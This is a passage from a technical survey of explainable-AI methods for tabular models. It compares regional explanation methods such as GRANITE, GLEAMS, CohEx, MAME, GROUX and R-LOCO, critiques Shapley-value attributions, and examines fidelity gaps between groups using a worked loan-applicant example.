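1. Choose the two explanations to reconcile, such as the pure and full effects.
2. For each feature, sort the region's records into up to 40 ranges, and try a split at each boundary between ranges.
3. Keep the split that leaves the least total disagreement in the two new regions.
4. Repeat within each new region. Stop if the tree reaches its maximum depth, if the disagreement is already very low, or if a split could not leave at least 20 records on each side.
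5. Go back up the tree and undo any split that reduced disagreement by less than a fixed penalty for each extra region.

Each region therefore has readable conditions, such as "working day, after 6 a.m.".

Herbinger and colleagues also prove that the approach targets the right quantities. If two methods fill in unknown features in the same way, the difference between their attributions for a feature is a weighted sum of the interactions that involve it. The weight of an interaction among several features is zero for pure effects, one for full effects, and one divided by the number of features in the interaction for Shapley values. In a region without interactions, these methods therefore give the same attributions. Herbinger and colleagues prove separately that the gap between marginal and conditional methods comes from dependence between features.

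### Results on real data

The main test used hourly records of bicycle rentals in 2011 and 2012, with ten features such as the hour, the temperature and whether it was a working day. GRANITE found three regions. Predicted rentals peaked in the rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days. In the early hours of working days, the curves for every feature were flat, so hardly anything affected the prediction, which the global curves had hidden.

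Herbinger and colleagues then repeated the test with three types of model, using training data to choose the regions and separate test data to measure disagreement. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained, with the range across the three models.

| Comparison | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local effects, pure and full | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
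| Global importance, pure and full | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Local effects, marginal and conditional | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Global importance, marginal and conditional | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

These are large reductions for so few regions. They were measured on test data, so they can't be due to splits that fitted quirks of the training records. But they come from one dataset, which has about 17,000 records and some very sharp divisions, such as the one between working days and weekends.

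A simulated robot arm was harder because its eight features, the angles of its joints, interact in complicated ways. GRANITE divided the data into eight regions, which left 64 curves to read. Herbinger and colleagues agree that this is overwhelming. They reduced the number of regions to four by including interactions between pairs of features in the explanations, so that the splits had to remove only interactions among three or more features. Even then, explanations of one pair of joints still differed strongly in two of the four regions.

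### What agreement leaves open

Methods can agree on one answer when another is also reasonable. When we divided the loan applicants by income, all six calculations gave a member of group A zero for low income and −18.3 for heavy debt. If we divide them by debt ratio instead, the 300 applicants with heavy debts have an average score of 35%, and low income lowers it to 5%. All six calculations again agree, but they now give −30 for low income and zero for heavy debt.

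Both partitions have two regions and no disagreement, so GRANITE's measure doesn't favor either one. The analyst who picks the partition therefore also picks which feature is blamed. The disagreement between methods is now between partitions, and the applicant may never be told about it.

The zeros are also easy to misread, because they mean only that a feature doesn't distinguish people within a region. In the bicycle data, for example, one standard measure ranked "working day" as the second most important feature, while a conditional measure gave it no importance, since the day of the week and the holiday calendar already determine it. Within GRANITE's regions, both measures gave it no importance. But some of those regions were defined by whether it was a working day, and Herbinger and colleagues point out that the feature still matters because it changes how the model behaves.

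An explanation must therefore report the conditions together with the attributions, as Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) recommend for their own tree-based method in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*. The low-income applicant should learn that their group's average score is 23.3%, compared with 73.5% overall, and that heavy debt lowered their own score further. These two drops add up to the full 68.5 points.

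Leaving the disagreement visible can also be useful. *XALIGN* (2026) displays three attribution methods side by side and treats differences between them as diagnostic, because they can point to interactions, parts of the data with few records, or places where the model behaves erratically. Agreement between the methods is some evidence that the explanation isn't an artefact of one technique, but it doesn't prove that the relationship the model learned is correct or causal.

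### Linear models in rectangular cells

Other methods look for regions without comparing two explanations. *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) looks for regions where the model is close to linear. It spreads artificial instances evenly over the range of the features and runs the model on them. It then splits the feature space into rectangular cells and fits a linear model in each. It stops splitting a cell when the linear model accounts for more than 95% of the variation in predictions or the cell has too few points.

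The conditions that define a cell are easy to read because each side of a rectangle is a limit on one feature. A new applicant's local explanation is the set of coefficients for their cell. Unlike LIME, GLEAMS also shows exactly where this explanation applies. For a global explanation, it averages the size of each feature's coefficients over all cells, giving larger cells more weight.

This weighting can be misleading, because a large cell may contain few people. Suppose debt ratios in the bank's data range from zero to 100%, and incomes range from zero to a million because one applicant earns a million. Group A would take up 1.8% of the space, although it contains 20% of the applicants. The global explanation would mostly describe how the model treats the rich. The evenly spread instances also include unrealistic combinations, as LIME's altered copies do.

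Visani and colleagues tested whether features with large attributions were also those that most affected the prediction nearby. On a wine dataset with a neural network, the rank correlation was 0.77 for GLEAMS, 0.53 for SHAP and 0.51 for LIME. On a house-price dataset with more features, it was 0.82 for SHAP, 0.63 for LIME and −0.19 for GLEAMS, which means that GLEAMS tended to rank the features in the wrong order. Visani and colleagues expect more artificial instances to help, but they didn't test this. GLEAMS also assumes that all features are continuous, which rules out a feature such as type of job.

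### CohEx and MAME

CohEx, the method of Meng and colleagues, adds an idea that ordinary clustering of SHAP values lacks. LIME and SHAP test the model on values from outside a group, so the model's behaviour elsewhere can affect the group's explanation. CohEx tries to prevent this by recalculating the attributions whenever the groups change:

1. Pick some instances at random as centres, and assign every other instance to the nearest centre.
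2. Calculate each instance's attributions using only data from its own group, and average them within the group.
3. Add or remove centres to make the attributions within each group more alike.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop improving. Then start again from other random centres, and keep the best result.

To test this, Meng and colleagues altered a model's predictions outside a group and measured how much the group's explanation changed. On bicycle data, the squared change was 0.50 for CohEx, clearly better than the 2.5 to 3.6 for the other methods.

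CohEx's groups are much less dependable. Meng and colleagues ran each method repeatedly on the same data and compared the groups on a scale where 100% means identical and 0% means no more alike than chance. CohEx scored 44% on the bicycle data and 33% on images of handwritten digits. REPID, which splits the data with a tree, scored 100% on both. An applicant could therefore get a different explanation if the bank ran CohEx again.

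CohEx also doesn't define its groups by readable conditions, so an applicant would have to measure their distance from every centre to find out which group they belong to. Meng and colleagues suggest that future work define groups by rules.

Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, avoid committing to one number of groups. Their method, MAME, builds a tree with one explanation for all the data at the top and one LIME explanation per instance at the bottom. Let θᵢ be the list of coefficients that explains instance i. MAME minimises the sum of three terms:

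- the error of each θᵢ in predicting the model's output near instance i
- a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which keeps the number of features small
- β Σ wᵢⱼ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖, a penalty for differences between explanations, summed over pairs of instances

When β is zero, each instance keeps its own explanation. As β rises, similar explanations merge, and eventually only one remains. Users can set a high weight wᵢⱼ for two instances that they think should have similar explanations.

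Merging explanations while still checking them against the model helps somewhat. Across five datasets, MAME's explanations had less error than those from clustering finished LIME results, by 8% for neural networks and 2% for random forests.

MAME doesn't state conditions for its groups. It gives a new case the explanation of the nearest training example. In a study of failing oil pumps, an expert noticed that two groups contained the same type of pump from different sets of manufacturers. This finding was useful, but the description came from the expert rather than from MAME.

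People can sometimes manage without exact conditions, however. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues asked 30 data scientists to study four groups of credit applicants, match ten new applicants to them and guess the model's predicted chance of repayment. The ten participants who saw MAME's groups matched 7.5 applicants correctly on average, and their typical error in the predicted chance was about 18 percentage points. Those who saw groups from submodular pick matched 2.9 correctly, compared with 2.5 expected from random matching, and were off by about 33 points.

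### How many regions to use

Each of these methods has a setting (tree depth, the expected number of groups or β) that controls the trade-off between brevity and detail. *Group Explainability Through Local Approximation* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures on this trade-off. Its method, GROUX, clusters the training data and fits a separate linear classifier to each group. The table shows how well the classifiers predicted the true outcomes within their own groups as the number of groups grew.

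| Average number of groups | Mean AUC within groups |
|---|---|
| 3.4 | 0.784 |
| 5.6 | 0.810 |
| 22.8 | 0.862 |
| 57.8 | 0.891 |

AUC (area under the curve) is normally the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. Here, AUC is identical to balanced accuracy in every reported comparison, which happens when AUC is calculated from yes-or-no answers instead of scores. So an AUC of 0.784 means that the classifiers' accuracy on the two classes averaged 78.4%.

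The benefit of extra groups falls quickly. Going from 3.4 to 5.6 groups adds about 1.2 percentage points per group. Going from 22.8 to 57.8 adds less than 0.1 per group, or three points in total, and few people would want to read 35 more explanations for that.

These figures are only indirect evidence about explaining a black box, because GROUX makes its own predictions rather than explaining another model's. They also don't reflect the difficulty of assigning a new case to the right group. When Setzu and colleagues assigned each case to the nearest group and tested the whole system, its mean AUC was 0.628, compared with 0.670 to 0.688 for ordinary interpretable models such as a single decision tree. After tuning for each dataset, GROUX reached 0.729, slightly above the best of the others at 0.717. More groups improved the separate classifiers, but dividing the data made the whole system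 worse unless it was carefully tuned.

GROUX doesn't describe its groups either. It found three groups in census data, with average ages of 36, 39 and 45. Education had a large weight in the first group and almost none in the third. Setzu and colleagues suggest that the third group probably includes many managers, whose education matters less by that stage of their careers. This is plausible, but the average ages are too close together for a 40-year-old to work out which group they are in.

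The right number of regions also depends on the model. In GRANITE's example, X₂ has only two values, so two regions are enough. Suppose instead that X₂ can take any value between −1 and 1, all equally likely. Dividing this range into k equal regions leaves 1/k² of the squared disagreement between pure and full effects. Two regions leave 25%, four leave about 6% and ten leave 1%, but no number of regions removes all of it. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly.

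In such cases, grouping the features may be better than grouping the people. Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that if features in different groups don't interact, a single explanation is best by every faithfulness measure they consider. In the loan example, treating income and debt as one feature gives the pair an attribution of −68.5, whichever of the six calculations we use. This approach needs no regions, but the applicant no longer learns how much income and debt each contributed.

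*Regional Explanations* (2026), which clusters instances by feature importance, also calls choosing the regions a key challenge. The right choice depends on the reader, so no theorem can settle it. An auditor comparing how a bank treats different applicants may prefer three regions, while a rejected applicant has no reason to care how many regions cover everyone else. A tree of explanations can serve both, because the auditor can read only the top levels and the applicant can follow a single path down.

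### Boundaries and small regions

People just on either side of a boundary get different explanations. This is correct if the model changes abruptly there, as the bank's model does at an income of 30,000. If the model changes gradually, the difference is an artefact. In the version of GRANITE's example where X₂ can be any value from −1 to 1, suppose the data are divided at zero. Raising X₁ by one raises the prediction by only 0.03 for an instance with X₂ = 0.01, and lowers it by 0.03 for an instance with X₂ = −0.01. But the average effects in their regions are 1.5 and −1.5, so these two almost identical instances get opposite explanations, each fifty times too large.

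More regions would reduce this error but not remove it. With four equal regions, the same two instances would get 0.75 and −0.75. Warning people who are close to a boundary is a sensible precaution, and it is easy when the regions have stated conditions. LIME's hidden ranges cause similar jumps in explanations of tabular data, but the reader can't see where the jumps occur.

Explanations of small regions are also less reliable because they rest on few records. GRANITE's default minimum is 20 per region. An average over 20 records has about five times as much random error as an average over 500, if the records vary equally. Meng and colleagues justify group explanations partly by noting that averaging reduces noise in local attributions, but this advantage shrinks with every split. In one of GRANITE's tests, on data from 442 diabetes patients, laboratory results mattered most for people with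 a low body-mass index. Dividing the patients by body-mass index, blood pressure and sex leaves roughly a hundred in each region, so these differences are more tentative than those in the bicycle data.

GLEAMS can generate as many instances as needed, but its smallest cells have a similar weakness. It sets the minimum cell size at d + 1 points, where d is the number of features, or at 20 if that is smaller. A linear model of d features has d + 1 coefficients, counting the constant, so it can generally fit d + 1 points perfectly whatever the black box does. A perfect fit in a cell of the minimum size is therefore no evidence that the explanation is right. With more than 19 features, 20 points are too few to determine the coefficients.

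## Whether an explanation picks out the features used for one individual

A local explanation should at the very least identify the features that the model used for the person who asked. Amoukou and Brunel, in *Regional Explanations*, argue that LIME and Shapley values often fail to do this, even with exact calculations and independent features. Their simplest test is a function of six features, each equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1:

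- If X₆ is at most 0, the model returns X₁ + X₂.
- If X₆ is above 0, the model returns X₃ + X₄.

X₅ has no effect. A bank's model would behave this way if it scored employees on two features and the self-employed on two others, with X₆ indicating the applicant's group.

One common global measure of a feature's importance is how much the average squared error rises when the model can't use it. Here the rise is 1/3 for X₆, 1/6 for each of X₁ to X₄, and zero for X₅. This ranking is correct for the whole population, but an employee can't learn from it that X₃ and X₄ played no part in their score. They can learn this from the two if-then lines above. So a global explanation by subgroup can identify the features used for every individual, which raises the question of whether methods designed for single predictions do as well.

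### Shapley values for one instance

We find the Shapley values by again averaging over every order of learning the features. We consider an instance with X₆ at most 0. Until we learn X₆, each formula has a 50% chance of applying, and any feature we haven't learned averages zero.

- Learning x₁ changes the expected prediction by x₁ if we already know X₆, and by 0.5x₁ if we don't. Each happens in half of the orders, so X₁ gets 0.75x₁.
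- Learning x₃ changes nothing if we already know X₆, but changes the expected prediction by 0.5x₃ if we don't. X₃ therefore gets 0.25x₃.
- X₆ gets 0.25(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄) by the same reasoning.

The table applies this to an employee for whom the model returns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The last column repeats the calculation using only other employees as reference data.

| Feature | Value | Role in this prediction | Shapley value, whole population | Shapley value, employees only |
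|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.2 | adds 0.2 | 0.150 | 0.2 |
| X₂ | 0.5 | adds 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| X₃ | 0.9 | none | 0.225 | 0 |
| X₄ | −0.4 | none | −0.100 | 0 |
| X₆ | at most 0 | selects the formula | 0.050 | 0 |

With the whole population as reference, X₃ gets more credit than X₁, although the model never used X₃ for this person. X₃ outranks X₁ whenever its absolute value is more than three times that of X₁, which happens for one instance in six.

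Restricting the reference data to employees fixes the problem, because the expected prediction then never involves X₃, and learning X₃ doesn't change it. But the value for X₆ falls to zero too, as income's did among the low-income applicants, so the explanation must also state the condition that defines the region.

Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version for models that divide the feature space into boxes and apply a separate linear formula in each. With independent features, an instance's Shapley values can depend on formulas from boxes that don't contain it. They describe some of the wrongly credited features as irrelevant both locally and globally, but "globally irrelevant" here means only that a feature doesn't help define the boxes. X₃ is globally irrelevant in this sense, even though it matters for half the population. X₅, which never affects the prediction, correctly gets a Shapley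 value of zero.

### The reply that Shapley values make a comparison

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, offer a way to understand these numbers. They prove that when a method fills in missing features from reference cases, each Shapley value is an average of comparisons with one reference case at a time. In the switching function, there are two types of comparison. Let r be the reference case:

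- If r is another employee, X₁ gets x₁ − r₁ and X₃ gets nothing.
- If r is self-employed, X₁ gets half of x₁ − r₁ and X₃ gets half of x₃ − r₃.

Since r averages zero, the overall averages are 0.75x₁ and 0.25x₃, as before. All of X₃'s credit comes from comparisons with people whom the model scores by the other formula. To turn one of those people into our employee, we have to change X₆, and X₃ affects the score until we do. The 0.225 is therefore part of a correct explanation of why this prediction differs from the average, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the model used the employee's X₃.

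This way of reading explanations has support from psychology. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites Miller's finding that people explain why one thing happened rather than another. Merrick and Taly conclude that whoever wants the explanation should choose the reference cases deliberately. Their example is a high-income borrower whom a lending model rejected with a predicted default risk of 0.28. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants, whose average was 0.05, these features contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts ranked first in both comparisons, but only the second showed that the other three features raised the borrower's predicted risk.

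Other work also treats the reference group as part of the question an explanation answers. *Do not explain without context* (2021) explains one credit applicant's prediction against the whole population, against customers who repaid and against customers who defaulted, and finds that the importance of each feature depends on the group. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses only harmless network records as references, so its explanations show how suspicious traffic differs from normal traffic. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) clusters the training data and automatically picks one cluster as the reference group for each instance, which comes close to using the instance's own region.

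I find the reply convincing as a defence of the mathematics, but less so as a defence of common practice.

A person who gets a list of attributions seldom chooses the reference group and may not know there is one. Averaging can also hide differences between the separate comparisons. In a bicycle-rental model that Merrick and Taly examined, the hour of the day was the largest factor in over 60% of the comparisons, but its average attribution was only 3 rentals because positive and negative values cancelled out. They suggest clustering the comparisons and reporting each cluster separately. For our employee, this would ideally give one explanation relative to other employees, with an attribution of 0 for X₃, and another relative to the self-employed, with 0.45 for X₃.

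### Comparing an instance with its neighbours

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, also object to using the whole population to explain how a model behaves near one instance. Their Neighbourhood SHAP gives more weight to reference cases closer to the instance.

They tested it on a day with a normalised temperature of 0.82, above the median of 0.50. Ordinary SHAP gave the temperature a positive attribution for bicycle rentals, since warm days generally have more rentals, but Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative one. Among days within 0.05 of that temperature, the correlation with rentals was −0.08, compared with +0.47 overall. The −0.08 correlation is very weak, so it better supports the claim that warmth stops increasing rentals on hot days than the claim that it reduces them.

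The user again has to choose a width. A very wide neighbourhood gives ordinary SHAP values, and every attribution shrinks to zero as the neighbourhood narrows. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) likewise finds that references centred on the instance give nonzero values only for strongly nonlinear or even-shaped functions. In the switching function, a small neighbourhood would remove the credit for X₃ but also most of the credit for X₁, because the neighbours would have nearly the same x₁. A region does better because it holds only X₆ to one side of the cutoff and lets X₁ vary. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues offer their method as a complement to ordinary SHAP and recommend plotting the attributions over a range of widths.

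### When the deciding feature gets zero

Changing the reference group doesn't always help. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two binary features, X₁ and X₂. If X₁ is 1, the model returns 1 whatever X₂ is. If X₁ is 0, the model returns 1.5 when X₂ is 1 and −0.5 when X₂ is 0.

When both features are 1, X₁ alone guarantees the prediction, yet its Shapley value is zero. Learning X₁ first raises the expected prediction from 0.75 to 1, while learning it after X₂ lowers it from 1.25 to 1, and the two changes cancel. X₂ gets the entire 0.25 difference between the prediction and the initial expected value. If we use only references with X₁ = 1, all the predictions are the same, so X₁ still gets zero, as does X₂.

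Létoffé and colleagues therefore change what the method divides among the features, so that it depends on whether known values guarantee the prediction. In a simple version, a set of features is worth 1 if its values guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. X₁ then gets 1 and X₂ gets 0. For our employee, X₁, X₂ and X₆ would get 1/3 each, because it takes all three to guarantee a score of 0.7.

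### What counts as using a feature

That answer includes X₆, whereas the Shapley values calculated among employees leave it out. According to Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, no single definition of an irrelevant feature is correct for every purpose. Several of their definitions give different answers for an employee with X₆ = −0.5:

| Feature | Can change some prediction | Can change this prediction by a small move | Improves predictions for employees |
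|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | yes | yes | yes |
| X₃, X₄ | yes | no | no |
| X₅ | no | no | no |
| X₆ | yes | no | yes |

X₃ and X₄ fail both tests that concern this employee, so the objection to crediting them holds under either test. Whether X₆ counts as relevant depends on the test. Raskutti and colleagues also warn against benchmarking methods against each other unless the methods aim at the same kind of relevance. This matters for the experiments below, because R-LOCO measures predictive loss and Shapley values measure differences between predictions.

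### How R-LOCO works

R-LOCO, the method of Amoukou and Brunel, stands for Regional Leave Out COvariates ("covariate" is another word for feature). It works as follows:

1. Train one model with all the features and another without each feature in turn. Six features require seven models.
2. For each record, measure how much worse the prediction gets without each feature. This turns the record into a list of losses, one per feature.
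3. Cluster the records by these lists, so that each cluster contains records that depend on the same features.
4. Average the losses within each cluster. These averages are the explanation for every member.
5. Give a new instance the explanation of the cluster to which it is closest in its original features.

For our employee, leaving out X₁ means replacing 0.2 with its average of zero, which gives a squared error of 0.04. The losses for X₁ to X₆ are 0.04, 0.25, 0, 0, 0 and 0.01. Averaged over all employees, the losses are 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0 and 1/3.

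So R-LOCO correctly assigns no importance to X₃ and X₄. But the employee's own losses for those features were already zero before averaging. These losses are the squares of what Herbinger and colleagues call full effects, the changes from learning each feature last. Clustering helps because losses estimated from trained models are noisy, and averaging reduces the noise. But averaging also discards information about the individual. Every employee gets the same 1/3 for X₁, whether x₁ is 0.2 or 0.9, and the explanation doesn't show whether X₁ raised or lowered the score.

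R-LOCO, like consistent rules, needs only recorded inputs and outputs. But it can miss features that duplicate each other, because a model trained without one can use the other.

Step 5 compares instances by all their original features, so irrelevant features can put a new case in the wrong cluster. The paper also defines the closest cluster as the one with the smallest total distance to its members, which favours small clusters. A cluster of ten members at a distance of 3 (total 30) would be chosen over a cluster of a hundred members at a distance of 1 (total 100). Using the average distance would avoid this.

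Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely within one region of a piecewise linear model, its attributions for features that don't define the regions depend only on that region's formula. This is false for X₆, which does define the regions. If the other formula were 10(X₃ + X₄), the employees' average loss for X₆ would rise from 1/3 to about 16.8, even though their own formula hadn't changed. For the other features, clustering errors have a proportionate effect. If a tenth of a cluster's members were really self-employed, X₃ would get about 0.03 instead of zero.

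### The controlled experiments

Amoukou and Brunel compared the methods on three functions whose active features they knew. The second function switches between two formulas that include squares and square roots. The hardest has two switches, each choosing between products of two features. For an instance with k active features, the score was the share of those features that the method ranked in its top k. They left the features that control the switches out of the scoring.

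| Method | Switching function | With squares and roots | With products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustered by original features | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LOCO (global) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

R-LOCO did best on all three functions, but its lead shrank as they became more complicated. Most of its errors came from finding the wrong regions, since it scored at least 94% when given the right ones. Clustering by losses, the main new idea, helped on the first two functions but added only two points on the hardest.

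LIME's 53% on the switching function is plausible because, with its default settings, only slightly more than half of the total weight goes to altered copies with X₆ on the employee's side. LIME therefore gives a used feature barely more credit than an unused one.

The 41% for Shapley values is much harder to explain. Picking two of the five scored features at random would find 40% of the active ones. But exact Shapley values give used features three times as much credit per unit, and by the formulas above they should find about 80%. Amoukou and Brunel say they used an exact method but don't explain the gap. Until someone does, the derivation is better evidence than the experiment. It shows that Shapley values are flawed for this purpose, but much less than the 41% suggests.

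The scoring also suits R-LOCO because it checks only which features a method ranks highest. It doesn't penalize a method for giving every employee the same numbers or reward one for showing that X₂ contributed more than X₁ to a particular score.

### Tests on real data

Nobody knows which features are truly active in real data, so Amoukou and Brunel used an indirect test. They trained XGBoost models on a diabetes dataset and on Californian house prices. For each instance, they set to zero the features that a method ranked highest and measured how much the model's error rose. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked features, which should raise the error only slightly if the method is good.

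R-LOCO beat the other methods on the diabetes data. On house prices, it was best at identifying the top three features, but the regional method of Laberge and colleagues was slightly better beyond the top three. R-LOCO was better at identifying unimportant features. Clustering SHAP values and averaging them within clusters did no better than ordinary SHAP on the diabetes data, which suggests that it matters what is clustered.

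These results are encouraging because the features in both datasets depend on one another. But the test measures the rise in error when a feature is missing, which is close to what R-LOCO measures. Setting features to zero can also create impossible instances, such as a Californian house at latitude zero if the researchers did not rescale the data first.

### A function that R-LOCO can't divide

Amoukou and Brunel also describe a case in which their clustering fails. Suppose the model returns X₂ when X₁ is at least 0 and −X₂ when X₁ is negative. The best prediction without X₁ is zero, because the two signs cancel, and the best prediction without X₂ is also zero. Removing either feature therefore gives a loss of X₂² in both regions, so clustering by losses can't separate them. R-LOCO still correctly identifies that the model uses both features, but it doesn't show that X₂ has opposite effects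 in the two regions.

They fix this by adding, for each feature, the signed difference between the full prediction and the prediction without that feature. This difference is X₂ on one side and −X₂ on the other, so they conclude that a clustering algorithm can easily tell the regions apart.

That works if X₂ is always positive, but not if it can have either sign, as in their other tests. An instance with X₁ positive and X₂ = −0.5 has losses of 0.25 and signed differences of −0.5, and so does an instance with X₁ negative and X₂ = 0.5. The clusters would therefore separate high predictions from low ones instead of separating the two regions. Dividing the signed difference for X₂ by X₂ would solve the problem here, because the result is 1 in one region and −1 in the other.

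### Models without sharp switches

All three test functions have pieces with sharp boundaries, which favours a method that looks for regions. Amoukou and Brunel acknowledge that most of their results concern piecewise linear models, and they urge caution in extending them to other models, partly because the true explanation is hard to define there. Neural networks with common activation functions are also piecewise linear, but their pieces are usually not the boxes that the theorem on Shapley values assumes, and there can be far too many to list.

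Suppose the bank's model instead shifts gradually from one formula to the other, giving X₁ + X₂ a weight of (1 − X₆)/2 and X₃ + X₄ the remaining weight. At X₆ = −1 it uses only X₁ and X₂, while just below zero it uses all four features almost equally. With the same two regions, R-LOCO gives X₁ seven times the importance of X₃ for everyone with X₆ at most 0, which is wrong at both ends of that range. Shapley values change with X₆, from 0.75x₁ and 0.25x₃ at X₆ = −1 to about 0.5x₁ and 0.5x₃ near zero. They are right near zero, but at X₆ = −1 they still attribute part of the prediction to X₃, which the model doesn't use there.

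## What a high fidelity score leaves unknown

Researchers usually judge a rule summary by its fidelity, which measures how closely its outputs match the model's. The score is easy to calculate and helps identify summaries that are plainly wrong. But it compares only outputs and averages over one set of records, so a summary can score above 90% and still misdescribe how the model treats a whole group of people, or name features that the model ignores.

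### Small groups and the average

In the loan example, an overall fidelity of 91.5% hid a precision of only 60% in group C. One remedy is to compare the summary with a crude alternative, group by group. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines skill as

1 − (the explanation's disagreement with the model) / (a reference predictor's disagreement with the model)

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no improvement on the reference. If the reference is "approve everyone", the loan summary's overall skill is 1 − 8.5/26.5, or 0.68. But its skill is zero in groups B and C, where the summary also approves everyone. All of the improvement comes from group A.

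Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how much fidelity differs between real social groups. They trained a neural network on each of four datasets and explained it with LIME and two global surrogates, a sparse decision tree and an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. For LIME, they checked whether each local model gave the right prediction for its own instance. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the worst-served group's fidelity fell below the average on held-out data.

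| Data | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 2 sexes | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Law students passing the bar | 5 racial groups | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Deaths in intensive care | 2 sexes | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 2 racial groups | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

In eight of the twelve tests, the shortfall was little more than a point. The law-school shortfalls were much larger, partly because the lowest score among five groups is usually lower than the lowest among two. Overall fidelity was above 85%, so the average did not reveal these shortfalls. On the census and law-school data, LIME's shortfall was larger than either surrogate's, so explaining predictions one at a time did not protect the worst-served group.

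The group with the lowest fidelity need not be a minority. On the census data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, and the lower of the two was 6.9 points below the overall average. With two groups, this shortfall equals the gap multiplied by the other group's share of the data. The other group therefore made up about a third of the data, and LIME was less faithful for the majority.

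SHAP had no fidelity gap between groups, but only because its attributions always add up to the exact prediction. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues left features out of the explanation, as people often do to keep it short. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) used a different measure, based on how the prediction changes when features are altered, and found significant gaps between groups in 30.6% of its tests. SHAP had the most gaps.

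Such gaps distort an auditor's comparisons between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that an explanation misstates the difference between two groups' approval rates by exactly the difference between its average errors in those groups. The bank's model approves 95% of group B and 60% of group C, but the summary approves everyone in both. The summary's approval rate is 5 points too high in B and 40 points too high in C, so it hides the 35-point difference between the groups. If most of group C belonged to one ethnic minority, an auditor who relied on the summary would miss the unequal treatment.

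An explanation can be worse for one group without using race or sex. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) traced faithfulness gaps in explanations written by language models to errors that certain feature values triggered, whatever the person's social group. Groups in which those values were more common got worse explanations. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found a similar pattern for a global linear surrogate of a neural network, using California housing data. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 (1 would be a perfect match) on ordinary test data and in high-income areas, but 0.29 in low-income areas, where the network's behaviour was far from linear.

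Faithfulness can differ between subgroups even without biased training data. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested six local attribution methods on five language models, partly with pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". Faithfulness differed significantly between male and female sentences, even for models trained only on an unbiased dataset. Removing the sensitive attribute from the model doesn't reliably fix such disparities. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), this reduced LIME's fidelity gaps in many simulations but increased them on census data.

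Balagopalan and colleagues gave extra weight to cases that LIME's first fit got wrong. This narrowed the fidelity gaps between groups on three of the four datasets, but some gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. Training the surrogate tree on equal numbers from each group mostly didn't help. Reporting fidelity separately for each group is easier and at least shows the gaps.

The same averaging affects the score of a single local explanation. Burger chose 50 points where a neural network was almost evenly split between two classes, fitted a simple model to 3,000 altered copies of each, and tested it on 4,500 new copies. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.054 over all the copies but 0.109 among those nearest the point. Only 4.3% of the copies were that close, so they hardly affected the average. The problem was artificial and had only two features, and the result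 may not hold for clear-cut predictions. For a borderline applicant, a good local score may mostly reflect how well the explanation fits other cases.

### Agreement on predictions but not on features

Suppose two columns in the bank's table, X₁ and X₂, have the same value for every applicant. The model rejects applicants whose X₁ is 1 and never uses X₂. An analyst explains the model with the rule "reject if X₂ is 1".

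| X₁ | X₂ | Occurs in the records | Model | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | reject | reject |
| 0 | 0 | yes | approve | approve |
| 1 | 0 | no | reject | approve |
| 0 | 1 | no | approve | reject |

The rule's fidelity is 100%, and testing it on more records of the same kind would not lower it. If X₁ were an applicant's ethnic group and X₂ the district they live in, the rule would not show which of the two the model uses, and that is what a regulator most needs to know. Real columns are rarely identical, but if these two differed for 2% of applicants, the rule's fidelity would still be 98%.

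In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) point out that when features are correlated, an explanation can match a model's predictions perfectly while using entirely different features. They also found in a user study that high-fidelity rule explanations can lead people to trust a model they would reject if they saw the model itself.

*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses "external fidelity" for agreement on predictions and "internal fidelity" for agreement on how the model reaches them. One way to check internal fidelity is to compare which features matter most in the model and in the rules. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) did this on 30 datasets and found that the two agreed better when its method considered feature importance when building the rules.

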